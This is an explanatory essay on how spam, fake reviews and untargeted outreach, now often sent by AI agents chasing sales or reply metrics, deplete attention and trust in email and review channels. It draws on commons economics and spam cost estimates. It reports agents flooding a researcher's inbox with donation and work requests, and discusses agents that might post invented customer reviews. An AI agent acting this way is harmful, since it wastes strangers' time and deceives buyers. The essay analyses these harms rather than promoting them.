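# How spam, fake reviews and mass outreach by profit-seeking agents damage shared channels

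## Shared channels, business metrics and low-trust tactics

A shared channel is a way of reaching or informing people that many parties use, such as email, the review pages of a shopping site, or a software project that accepts reports from anyone. These channels work because most users are honest and send no more than they need to. AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending email, posting or buying with little human supervision. They now use shared channels to earn money for their operators, and some of the tactics that earn money also damage the channels.

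In September 2026 Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week from agents that people had separately created on the platform iLands. Most of the emails mentioned his research and then asked for a donation or offered work for pay, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026). Each one takes only a moment to delete. The platform's founder found no central directive behind the emails, but he conceded that they were a real burden on recipients.

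Email delivery is the most familiar thing at stake. Anyone writing to a stranger, such as a small supplier or a student with a question for a researcher, needs the message to arrive and the recipient to be willing to open it. Review systems matter to buyers who cannot inspect a product before paying, and to honest sellers who have little to show beyond satisfied customers. The openness of platforms to strangers is also at risk. An employer who reads every application, or a maintainer who looks at every bug report, extends some trust in advance, which most helps people with no reputation or inside contacts. If the applications and reports turn to junk, the easiest response is to stop accepting them from unknown people.

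### Terms

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or firm that sets it to work. The principal usually gives it a business metric to raise, such as sales, meetings booked, replies or an account balance. A low-trust tactic gains something by using up other people's trust or attention, as spam, fake reviews and untargeted mass outreach do. The term covers both lawful and unlawful acts, whatever the agent or its principal intended.

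The harm such a tactic does to outsiders is an externality. In *What Are Externalities?*, an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) applies the word to effects that fall on people not directly involved in a transaction and that are not fully reflected in the price. Pollution is the textbook case, since a factory pays for its fuel and labour but not for the damage to its neighbours' health. Externalities can also be benefits, as when an honest review helps later buyers but typically earns its author nothing.

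Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared resources, sorts goods by two properties in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). The first is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others, which she calls subtractability, and the second is how hard it is to keep people out. Both are matters of degree.

| | Hard to keep people out | Easy to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
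| **Use leaves less for others** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater | Private goods: food, clothing |
| **Use leaves about as much for others** | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

Users of a common-pool resource can deplete it because each gains from taking more and bears only part of the loss. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. It does not always happen, and formal models specify when it does. Ostrom describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overharvested a shared resource, then took less once the experimenters let them talk to one another. Separately run agents that write to the same stranger resemble the isolated participants, unless somebody lets them see what the others have already sent.

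### Why attention and trust run out when email does not

Sending one more email barely reduces anyone else's ability to send one. *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, a Next Web article about business-to-business (B2B) selling by an insider at the sales-outreach firm Belkins, argues that the resources that run short are buyers' attention, trust in the channel, and sender reputation. Sender reputation is a mailbox provider's estimate, based on past behaviour, of how much recipients want mail from a domain or address.

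Attention is the clearest of these, because a minute spent on one message is unavailable for any other. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) argue on this ground in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* for treating attention as a commons. They concede that it fits the other half of the definition, non-excludability, less neatly. A person can choose one book over another, so individual attention is excludable in principle, but a shout or a notification takes some of it before the person can refuse. They write mainly about social media, but the point also applies to email, because spam filters miss some messages and recipients must look at the sender's name and subject line to decide to read no further.

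Trust is lost differently. Reading a rating does not use it up, so the information on a review page is close to a public good. But fake reviews weaken readers' belief that ratings mostly come from real customers. Suppose 95 of 100 five-star reviews come from satisfied buyers, so a reader can rely on nearly any of them. If sellers then add 95 more fakes, a five-star review picked at random is slightly more likely to be fake than real, and the honest reviews become much less useful even though they have not changed.

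Sender reputation is the least shared of the three resources. It belongs to a domain or address, so a sender who abuses it mostly hurts the delivery of its own mail. The damage spreads when many senders use the same domain, or when mailbox providers respond to a surge of spam by tightening their filters for everyone.

Belkins's own figures are consistent with recipients paying less attention to cold emails, which are messages to people the sender has had no earlier contact with. In 2025 the firm analysed more than 7.5 million of them and found that 0.45% got a reply. The average reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of the year to 0.40% in the second. The Next Web article rightly warns against blaming AI for the fall. The season, the economy, poorer targeting or worse deliverability (the chance that a message reaches the inbox instead of being blocked or filed as spam) could each have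 caused it, and one firm's data from two half-years is not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Deception, unwanted contact and useful contact

What people and agents do in these channels falls into three kinds: illegal deception, lawful but unwanted contact, and useful contact from strangers.

Fake reviews are the clear case of illegal deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found reason to believe that fake reviews, and reviews that sellers paid for on condition of a particular verdict, were prevalent. It then issued its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which forbids businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. The rule also forbids buying such reviews if the business knew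 or should have known that they were false. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to firms under suspicion, gives a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A firm whose agent posted reviews as invented customers would be misrepresenting whether the reviewers exist.

In its answers to questions from businesses, the FTC explains that the prohibition allows a firm to ask all its buyers for reviews and to reward them for writing one, as long as the reward does not depend on what they say. Hiding the reward may break other laws. Because the rule concerns reviewers' experiences rather than their opinions, it does not apply to a reviewer who falsely claims to like a product.

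Much cold outreach, by contrast, is lawful. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act governs commercial email, including mail between businesses. According to the FTC's guide, the act requires accurate sender details, an honest subject line, a disclosure that the message is an advertisement, a postal address and a way to opt out, which the sender must honour within 10 business days. It does not require prior consent, so a firm can email every address it has lawfully obtained, as long as it stops when a recipient asks. The firm remains responsible if it hires another company to send the mail. The guide does not discuss AI agents, but a firm that is responsible for a contractor's mail is presumably also responsible for mail sent by its own software.

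British law sets different limits, which depend on the recipient. According to the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, the rules on electronic marketing let a firm email a company without consent if the firm does not hide its identity and gives an address for opting out. A firm needs consent to email sole traders and some partnerships, unless it collected their details during a sale or negotiation, is marketing similar products, and gave them a chance to opt out then and in every later message. Data-protection law also applies wherever the address identifies a person. The same pitch can therefore be lawful when sent to a plumbing company and unlawful when sent to a self-employed plumber, and in neither country does the law depend directly on whether the recipient welcomed it.

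Some recipients welcome unsolicited messages. Even The Next Web article, which mostly complains about outreach, points out that buyers benefit from learning about products they did not know existed, and that new companies need a way to reach markets where nobody knows them. Journalists depend on tips from strangers, and software maintainers depend on bug reports. Whether a message is useful depends not only on its text but also on the recipient and on what else has arrived that week. One thoughtful question about a scholar's work may start a good correspondence, but the fortieth in a week probably will not.

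These distinctions affect what can be done about each kind of conduct. Nobody uses fake reviews honestly, so banning them has few drawbacks beyond the work of enforcement and the occasional mistake. A ban on cold email would also block useful messages, and any filter, fee or limit has to balance stopping unwanted messages against letting useful ones through. The distinctions also affect how to judge an agent. An agent that invents a customer has broken a rule that anyone could have written for it in advance, whereas an agent can send ten thousand emails at its principal's request without breaking the law, so obeying the law is not enough to make it stop.

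### What the sender's numbers leave out

A firm's sales software counts messages, replies, meetings and revenue because the firm uses those numbers to pay people and make plans. It has no comparable reason to count the minutes that strangers lose. At Belkins's average reply rate of 0.45%, one reply takes about 222 emails. Suppose each of the other 221 reached a person who needed five seconds to dismiss it. Strangers would then spend about 18 minutes per reply, while the sender's records would show one reply and perhaps a meeting. American law recognises that lost time only after a violation, when redress may include its value to consumers, according to the FTC guide.

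Part of the harm comes back to the sender, because mailbox providers watch the complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients mark as spam. Google advises bulk senders to keep it below 0.1%, or one complaint per thousand messages, and to prevent it from reaching 0.3%, because higher rates hurt delivery. Senders therefore have a selfish reason not to infuriate people, but much less reason to avoid wasting their time, since most bored recipients don't complain and deleting a message doesn't raise the complaint rate. In a survey of 1,009 full-time workers by Firmable, a sales-data vendor, 52% said they delete cold outreach unread, 30% said they skim it and then discard it, and 1% said they almost always reply (Rijo, 2026, *52% of professionals delete cold outreach unread, Firmable finds*).

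Later senders lose out too, because people who delete cold email unread also delete messages from suppliers with a good reason to write. In the same survey, 61% of the workers distrusted pitches written by AI. A vendor's survey of self-reported habits can't show that earlier spam caused them, though it probably played some part. No company's accounts show this loss of credibility. The earlier sender never learns of it, and the later one sees a low reply rate but can't tell who caused it.

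With fake reviews, too, the seller records the extra sales, while the losses fall on consumers who rely on reviews and competitors who work to comply with the law. The FTC names both groups when it describes fake reviews as having "polluted the marketplace."

A principal could choose a wider metric. The Next Web article recommends that sales teams also track unsubscribes, negative replies and contacts they have approached repeatedly without a response. Those numbers would help, although they mostly measure harm that threatens the sender's own future mail. A human salesperson with a narrow target may still hold back out of embarrassment or consideration for others, but an agent's restraint depends on its training and instructions, and an instruction just to raise replies doesn't add any.

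### What AI agents change

The cost per message has dropped because research and writing that once took a salesperson hours now take seconds. Microsoft and HubSpot, two large vendors of sales software, market agents that find or qualify potential customers with limited supervision. A campaign that once needed a reply from one recipient in 50 to cover its costs may now need only one in 500.

Tailoring a message to its recipient has also become easy, which makes it less informative. A letter that mentioned the recipient's recent talk used to signal serious interest, because few people would research a stranger without a serious reason to approach them. Now that software can find and mention such facts for every address on a list, the mention shows only that the sender has the software.

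The number of senders also grows, because someone who would never have run a mail campaign can start an agent and leave it to look for customers, as iLands users did. A cap on each sender's volume does little against many senders who each stay under it.

The incentive is much older than AI agents. Spam nearly overwhelmed email soon after its wide adoption, and Koebler credits Google and other providers with largely solving the problem. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. In 2017 the FTC brought a case against trampoline sellers who ran review sites that posed as independent. None of this required a language model, so the record of human spammers and review forgers is still good evidence of the incentive's effects. Email's survival is also a reason for some caution about predictions of collapse. It is an empirical question whether the old defences hold against messages that are cheap,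 individually tailored and spread across many separate senders.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show under what conditions self-interested senders ruin a channel, but not whether those conditions hold in a given inbox. Estimates of the cost of spam give a sense of scale but depend heavily on assumptions, such as the monetary value given to a minute of a recipient's time. Field data on email and reviews record real behaviour with real money at stake, but most of those data concern human senders, and causes are often hard to separate. Records from platforms that receive job applications, bug reports and posts can show how volume and quality changed once text became easy to generate, though a platform often cannot tell which submissions a machine wrote. In simulated markets, researchers can give an agent a sales target, change one instruction and observe what it does, which no field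 study allows. However, the customers are artificial, and the agent may behave differently with real recipients. Simulations of shared resources test only whether agents hold back when their own use visibly depletes what all of them need. Reports of deployed agents can establish that something has happened outside the laboratory but not how often, because reporters hear from people whom agents have bothered and seldom from people whom agents chose not to contact.

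## Theory: when many senders or sellers ruin a channel they all need

Economists first worked out the theory of overused resources for fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation happened because the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used to exploit them. The owner of a private fishing ground could collect that income by charging for access, and would turn boats away once extra boats reduced the total. Nobody owns the open sea, so any profit attracts more boats until the average one only covers its costs.

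The biologist Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in 1968, using the example of a pasture open to all, where herders keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin acknowledged that Lloyd had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s, but Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that he did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's article influential but conceptually flawed. Hardin attributed the problem to free will in a world with limited carrying capacity and favoured coercive remedies, whereas in Gordon's argument the cause is the lack of an owner.

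Ostrom objected that such models treat users like prisoners held in separate cells, though most fishers and farmers can talk to one another and change their own rules. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* drew on a large collection of field studies. Her colleagues compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. The pessimistic prediction did hold in some places, mainly where people did not know one another and could not communicate effectively.

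Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases where users had kept a resource going for a long time. The limits of the resource and who may use it are clearly defined. Rules suit local conditions, and users contribute in proportion to the benefits they receive. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. The monitors who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start mild and get heavier for people who keep breaking the rules. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government recognises their right to make rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation manage it.

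*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 studies. The average study scored 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and at least twice as many cases supported each principle as contradicted it. The evidence for clear user boundaries was strong. But the communities studied managed resources such as forests and fisheries, and their members could usually recognise one another.

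Several of the principles fail when users are anonymous and a new identity costs almost nothing. A boundary can't keep out illegitimate senders if anyone can open another account. Monitors can still watch the resource, for instance by counting complaints, but they can't tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one. Penalties can't increase with repeat offenses, because a sender who returns under a new name looks like a first offender. Collective rule-making is also vulnerable if one firm can use separate accounts to cast a thousand votes.

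*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive under these conditions if, by convention, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. Even honest newcomers are treated poorly under this convention. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, sustains significantly more cooperation.

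### Congestion: too many messages for the attention available

A simple model shows how senders overfill a channel even when none of them lies. *N* senders write to the same people, whose attention is *K*, the number of messages at which one more would earn nothing. A message earns *v* when it has the recipients' full attention, and its return falls in a straight line as the total number of messages, *X*, goes up. Each message costs *c* to send. A sender who sends *x* messages therefore makes a profit of

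*x* [*v*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *c*].

One more message brings in *v*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *c*. It also lowers the return on every other message by *v*/*K*, but the sender only cares about the loss on its own *x* messages, which is *xv*/*K*. It stops adding messages when the gain equals that loss:

*v*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *c* = *xv*/*K*.

If the senders are identical, each sends *X*/*N*. Putting that in place of *x* and rearranging gives the equilibrium volume:

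*X* = *N*/(*N* + 1) · *K*(1 − *c*/*v*).

Senders who acted as one would count the loss each extra message causes across all *X* messages. Setting *N* = 1 in the formula gives the volume that maximises their joint profit, which is half of *K*(1 − *c*/*v*). As *N* grows, the volume approaches the whole of *K*(1 − *c*/*v*), where a message earns exactly what it costs and no sender earns any rent, as in Gordon's fishery.

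With *v* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *K* = 1,000, the joint optimum is 400 messages, each earning 0.6 and costing 0.2, for a joint profit of 160. Nine separate senders send 80 each, or 720 in all, and make a joint profit of 57.6. At that point, an extra message would lower its sender's returns on its other messages by 0.08 and the other eight senders' returns by 0.64. If one sender alone cut its volume to 44, about a ninth of the joint optimum, its profit would fall from 6.4 to 5.1, while each of the others' profits would rise from 6.4 to 9.2.

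Ostrom's laboratory experiments used a game of the same form, based on Gordon's model. Eight people each divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on everybody's investment. The formula implies that eight users will invest 16/9 of the best total, which matches the game's predicted total of 64 tokens and best total of 36. Groups that could not communicate invested even more than 64. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines reached 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines.

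AI agents lower *c*, and the effect depends on the number of senders. The table shows the equilibrium at the old value of *c* and at a tenth of it.

| Cost per message | Senders | Messages | Return per message | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (joint optimum) | 400 | 0.60 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 720 | 0.28 | 57.6 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 792 | 0.208 | 6.3 |
| 0.02 | 1 (joint optimum) | 490 | 0.51 | 240.1 |
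| 0.02 | 9 | 882 | 0.118 | 86.4 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 970 | 0.030 | 9.5 |

With nine senders, the cheaper technology cuts the return per message from 0.28 to 0.118, yet joint profit rises from 57.6 to 86.4. Senders can therefore be better off even when reply rates fall. If they had kept to 720 messages, the saving would have raised their profit by 129.6, but the extra mail cancels more than three quarters of that gain. The remaining gain also depends on the number of senders staying the same, and agents make it easier for new senders to start. At the lower cost, fifteen senders together earn less than nine did at the higher cost.

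None of these figures includes the recipients. Suppose that each message costs them *r* in time and annoyance, after allowing for anything useful in it. The total for senders and recipients together is then *X*[*v*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *c* − *r*], which is highest at

*X* = ½*K*(1 − (*c* + *r*)/*v*).

This is below the senders' joint optimum whenever *r* is positive. With *r* = 0.1 and the old sending cost, it is 350 messages, so even senders who all kept to their joint optimum would send 50 too many. Nine competing senders would cost recipients 72 and earn 57.6. The externality ratio, which is the cost imposed on others divided by the gain to those imposing it, is therefore 1.25. At the lower sending cost, the ratio falls to about 1.0 with nine senders but is about 10 with 99. It is so high with 99 mainly because competition leaves the senders almost no profit, since recipients are only slightly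 worse off than with nine.

If the average message is worth more to recipients than the time it takes, *r* is negative and the senders' optimum is too low for society. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models both possibilities. In the model, senders differ in how much they stand to earn. Recipients decide how many messages to open by weighing the effort against the average benefit, then pick which ones at random. When sending is expensive, recipients open everything and would open more if they received it, so a small subsidy on sending helps. When sending is cheap, they leave some messages unopened, and a small tax helps because it removes the least profitable messages and gives the others a better chance of being opened. Recipients also contribute to the problem, because those who give up on a crowded inbox ignore what senders lose, just as senders ignore the harm they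 do to one another.

A charge on messages can help the senders who pay it. In the nine-sender example, a tax of about 0.36 per message would cut the volume from 720 to 400. The senders would earn the full 160 if the revenue were returned to them in equal lump sums, but only about 18 if the government kept it. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion for senders who can choose whom to write to. When communication is cheap, raising its cost benefits most recipients. It also benefits all the senders if they get the tax back as lump sums or if they know enough about the recipients. The higher cost shifts the work of screening from recipients to senders, who can do it better because they already know what is in their messages.

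### Renewal: trust that takes time to grow back

In the congestion model the damage disappears as soon as the volume drops. Trust recovers more slowly, as fish stocks do. Let *T* be the recipients' trust in a channel and *M* its level when nobody abuses it. Trust regrows at rate *g*, more slowly as it nears *M*, and each message destroys a fraction *q* of whatever trust is left:

change in *T* per period = *gT*(1 − *T*/*M*) − *qXT*.

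Trust is steady when regrowth equals damage, which happens at

*T* = *M*(1 − *qX*/*g*).

With *g* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, sending 300 messages every period leaves 40% of the original trust, and sending 500 leaves none. These values are only illustrative. The equation treats every message as harmful, but a useful message may well build trust, so *X* is better understood as the number of low-trust messages.

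If a message's return is proportional to trust, the total return is highest at 250 messages, which leave half the trust intact. Sending 400 messages brings in about a third less. The equilibrium formula from the congestion model also applies here, with *g*/*q* = 500 in place of *K*. Nine senders who each settle on a steady volume would send 360 messages in total when a message costs 0.2, leaving 28% of the trust. At a cost of 0.02, they would send 441 and leave about 12%.

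The cost of sending therefore protects the channel. Nobody keeps sending messages that lose money, so in the long run trust doesn't fall below *c*/*v*, however many senders there are. That floor is 20% when a message costs 0.2, 2% when it costs 0.02, and zero when it is free.

Trust responds to sending with a delay, which makes the damage hard to notice and slow to repair. Sending 500 messages per period eventually destroys all trust, but if trust starts at 100%, half remains after two periods and about 17% after ten. A firm that briefly tests a campaign would see good returns and might reasonably expand it. If everyone later stopped sending, trust would take about three periods to rise from 20% to 50%, but nearly eight to rise from 2% to 50%. From zero it would never recover, because in the equation new trust grows out of existing trust.

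### Signal dilution: ratings and letters that stop informing

Fake reviews deprive buyers of information, and the economist George Akerlof described a related problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw them, and the average gets worse. Reviews can prevent this by helping buyers identify good products.

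Suppose that half of all products are good, and that honest reviewers give five stars to good products 80% of the time and to bad ones 20% of the time. A buyer who reads one five-star review can work out the chance that the product is good with Bayes' rule:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

If sellers of bad products buy 30% of their reviews, all with five stars, a bad product's chance of getting five stars rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The buyer's estimate of the chance that a five-star product is good falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.44), or about 65%. If they buy 75%, good and bad products both get five stars 80% of the time, so a five-star review leaves the buyer's estimate at 50%, where it started. Above 75%, five stars would count slightly against the product.

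Reading more reviews helps only up to a point. When 30% of a bad product's reviews are bought, three independent five-star reviews put the chance that a product is good at about 86%, so a buyer has to read two or three reviews to learn what they used to learn from one. At 75%, reading more reviews doesn't help, because good and bad products have the same distribution of ratings. Honest sellers can't restore the signal by buying reviews too. If 30% of good products' reviews were also bought, the chance that a product is good after one five-star review would rise only from 65% to 66%.

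Akerlof's process can then start again. Suppose a good product is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $60 to make, while a bad one is worth nothing. A buyer who has seen one five-star review would pay up to $80 if all reviews are honest, about $65 if sellers of bad products buy 30% of their reviews, and $50 if they buy 75%. At $50, the maker of the good product loses money and leaves the market.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets explains what makes a signal informative. Employers can use education to identify able people, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. The same reasoning applies to tailored letters. Suppose a letter takes $20 worth of effort to write, and is worth $50 to somebody with a serious proposal but only $5 to somebody who writes to everyone. Only the serious person writes it, so the recipient learns something from the tailoring.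 The same would happen at any cost between $5 and $50. If software brings the cost down to ten cents, both people write tailored letters, and the recipient can no longer use the tailoring to tell them apart.

Dilution can also change who uses a channel. Anderson and de Palma consider two classes of message, one more profitable for senders and the other more useful to recipients. Recipients open messages at random, so senders of the profitable class keep adding messages until they only just break even. Senders of the useful class would lose money at that point, so they stay out. Anderson and de Palma call this Gresham's law of junk mail, after the rule that bad money drives out good. If the profitable messages aren't worth opening, recipients stop looking and the channel closes, even though senders and recipients would both have gained from the useful messages. A charge on sending wouldn't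 fix this, because it would deter the less profitable senders first. For example, a student who emails a question to a researcher makes no money from it and might be the first to give up.

### When no tragedy follows

The congestion model predicts little harm to senders when there are few of them. Two senders together still earn 89% of the most they could earn jointly, compared with 36% for nine senders and 4% for 99. A few firms can also monitor one another and agree to limit their mail, although they would still send too much for society if the mail makes recipients worse off.

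A private and lasting reputation removes much of the conflict over trust, although even a perfect reputation system would leave attention shared. If a sender's messages reduce trust only in its own address, the sender bears the whole loss and chooses the volume that is best for it in the long run. But the reputation has to last. With the numbers from the renewal model, a careful sender with steady trust earns 125 per period, before costs. A sender who sends 500 messages per period from a new address earns about 347 per period over the first two periods, and can then switch to another address. Switching works only if new addresses start with full trust. If they have to build trust first, as in Friedman and Resnick's convention, the strategy fails, but honest newcomers also have to wait.

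A filter raises the cost of reaching a person. If it blocks a share *f* of a sender's messages, each delivered message costs *c*/(1 − *f*). At a sending cost of 0.02, a filter that blocks 90% brings the cost per delivered message back to 0.2. Nine senders would then get 720 messages through, as they did before the technology improved, but would have to send 7,200. Blocking 98% would make sending pointless. If the sending cost fell to 0.002, a filter would have to block 99.8% to make sending pointless, so filters have to improve as messages get cheaper. A filter that mistakenly blocks useful messages raises the cost of delivering them in the same way. Anderson and de Palma also consider recipients who sort messages by their outward appearance before opening any. Their main results still hold, because the messages that look promising compete with one another in the same way.

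A channel owner who can exclude senders has a reason to prevent congestion. A sender would pay twice as much for a message that is certain to be read as for one with a 50% chance of being read, so the owner can halve the number of messages, keep the same revenue and save on delivery. In Anderson and de Palma's model, a monopoly owner therefore sets a price at which recipients read everything that arrives. This is not necessarily good for society, because the owner may charge so much that worthwhile messages never arrive or, if receiving a message is itself a nuisance, may ignore that and let in too many.

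A shared resource can also survive without an owner, even with many greedy users, if other users have enough reason to hold back. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies a renewable resource that several populations share. In each of *M* greedy populations, a leader chooses how fast to extract and earns that rate times the resource's level. Another population, the responsible one, has a policy that rewards its members for consuming less when the resource is scarce, which helps to restore it. Vahmian and Paarporn prove that, among choices that don't destroy the resource, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the greedy leaders extract at the same rate. In one special case, the leaders' total extraction is *M*/(*M* + 1) of the capacity, the same fraction as in the congestion model.

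As the number of greedy populations grows, their total extraction approaches capacity and each one's payoff falls towards zero. The amount of the resource left depends on the responsible population. When the resource is nearly depleted and others consume little, its members gain *b* by also consuming little. When the resource is plentiful and others consume little, they would gain *t* by consuming a lot. If *b* is positive, the resource level settles at *b*/(*b* + *t*). In the numerical examples *t* is 2.1, so a *b* of 0.8 leaves about 28% of the resource and a *b* of 0.2 leaves about 9%. If *b* is zero or negative, the level falls towards zero.

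This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. When extraction exactly equals the rate at which the responsible population can restore the resource, the model allows a range of stable resource levels from zero upwards, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume the highest. The model also has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone and no leader can restore it by stopping alone, because the others take too much. These leaders can see how much the others extract, but firms that write to the same stranger usually see only their own reply rates.

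## Email: what spam costs others and how filters spread the loss

*The Economics of Spam* (2012), by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, is the best-known attempt to measure both what spammers gain and what everyone else loses. Its estimate of the cost to American firms and consumers was almost $20 billion a year, well below the $50 billion that other authors often gave. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million a year worldwide. The externality ratio, meaning the cost to others per dollar of revenue, was therefore about 100 to 1.

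### How Rao and Reiley built the ratio

Most of the cost is recipients' time. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explains in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* that Rao and Reiley assumed each spam message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with. At an average wage of $25 an hour, that is about 3.5 cents. The yearly total is $14 billion, which implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day.

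Technology accounts for another $6.5 billion, a rough estimate that Gans compares to the annual revenue of the security firm Symantec. In *The economics of spam*, Hern (2012) quotes the paper's statement that email needs more than five times the server capacity it would need without spam.

These sums would be far larger if nobody filtered email. Rao and Reiley estimate that people would then receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion a year. They warn against taking that number literally, because few people would keep using email then.

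Spammers' revenue was harder to estimate because they don't publish accounts. Rao and Reiley relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated botnets, networks of malware-infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary by the journal's managing editor, describes one such study. The researchers altered 345 million drug advertisements that a botnet was sending, to track what happened to them. Blacklists of known spam sources stopped three quarters of the advertisements. The remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one in three million.

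A rough calculation with these numbers shows why the ratio is so high. If 1% of the original 345 million messages reached an inbox, in line with Rao and Reiley's estimate of the share of spam that gets past filters, recipients lost about $120,000 worth of time at 3.5 cents per message. That is more than $4,000 for each attempted purchase, many times the price of a packet of pills.

In the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao estimate that the ratio for spam is at least 100 times that for car pollution and three times that for car theft. That puts car theft at about 33 and car pollution at 1 or less. Drivers get value from most of their trips, which offsets much of the harm from the exhaust. A car thief gains less, because a stolen car sells for much less than it was worth to its owner. The ratio for spam is higher still because millions of people have to deal with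 a message before anyone buys. The ratio measures waste per dollar gained, so a higher one doesn't mean that spam does more total harm than car theft or pollution.

### How well the estimate holds up

Gans mainly objects to the assumption that dealing with a spam message takes five seconds. People he asked said it takes more like one second, which would reduce the cost of users' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. His survey was quick and informal, but the estimate depends heavily on this number. He adds that using the average wage could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on who receives the spam.

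He also points out that spending on security is income for security firms, so the true cost of technology is hard to know. This objection is weaker, because an engineer who builds spam filters could have built something else, and society loses that other work even though the engineer is paid. Only the firms' extra profit is purely a transfer. Finally, Gans puts the spammers' gain at $300 million rather than $200 million. The table shows how much these changes matter.

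| Assumptions | Cost to others | Gain to senders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Reiley's totals | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
| One second per message | $9.3 billion | $200 million | 47 |
| One second, larger gain | $9.3 billion | $300 million | 31 |
| One second, larger gain, no technology costs | $2.8 billion | $300 million | 9 |

The last row is too kind to spammers, because filters do cost money, and it still leaves a ratio of 9 to 1.

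Other choices make the published ratio too low. Rao and Reiley compare American costs with worldwide revenue. Including other countries' costs, or counting only revenue from Americans, would raise the ratio. If half the revenue came from Americans, the ratio for the United States alone would be 200. They also use gross revenue, some of which paid for making the pills and renting the botnets, so the ratio of cost to profit would be higher.

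The estimate is also old. It covers the pill sellers and botnets of around 2010, and no newer estimate of similar scope seems to have replaced it. More recent figures tend to measure the amount of spam instead of its cost. According to Digitalisation World's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report* (2026), the email-security firm Barracuda analysed 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and found that one in three was malicious or unwanted. The share may have been about three quarters in early 2011, since the shutdown of a botnet called Rustock that March coincided with a one-third fall in spam and a one-quarter fall in all email. These two shares don't establish a trend, because the first comes from a single firm's data and the second is an inference about worldwide traffic.

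A bigger difficulty is that Rao and Reiley studied criminal spam, while many AI agents send lawful sales emails. In the botnet study, one attempted purchase took about 12 million messages. Belkins, the sales-outreach firm, got one reply for every 222. If the other 221 recipients each lose five seconds, they lose 18 minutes in total, worth about $7.70 at Rao and Reiley's wage. If one reply in 20 leads to a sale with a profit of $1,000, the average reply is worth $50, and the ratio of the recipients' loss to the sender's profit is only about 0.15. If the recipients are managers who earn $100 an hour and spend ten seconds on each message, the ratio is about 1.2.

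These figures leave out the cost of filtering, lost trust in later senders and competitors' lost sales. Even so, 100 to 1 is a poor default for a firm that sells a real product to plausible customers, because targeting changes the ratio a lot. Under the first set of assumptions, an agent that needed 22,200 emails for each reply would have a ratio of about 15 to 1.

Gans also suggests that if people spend between $8 billion and $20 billion a year keeping email usable, that is the price of letting strangers write to one another. He wonders whether it is worth paying, and whether people might prefer to receive email only from approved contacts. His estimate leaves out the loss if strangers with something useful to say could no longer get through. For now, most people accept email from strangers and rely on filters.

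### How a message reaches the inbox

The receiving server first tries to establish who sent the message, because anyone can type a false address in the "From" line. Three standards help with this:

- SPF is a public record in which a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM is a cryptographic signature that lets the receiving server check that the domain's owner really sent the message.
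- DMARC is a public instruction about what to do with messages that fail these checks. To pass DMARC, the domain that SPF or DKIM has verified must match the one in the "From" line.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although they may set DMARC to take no action against messages that fail its checks.

Authentication is useful because it ties each message to a domain, which lets the mailbox provider judge the domain by its past behaviour. It doesn't show that anybody wants the message, and a spammer can authenticate a domain as easily as a hospital can.

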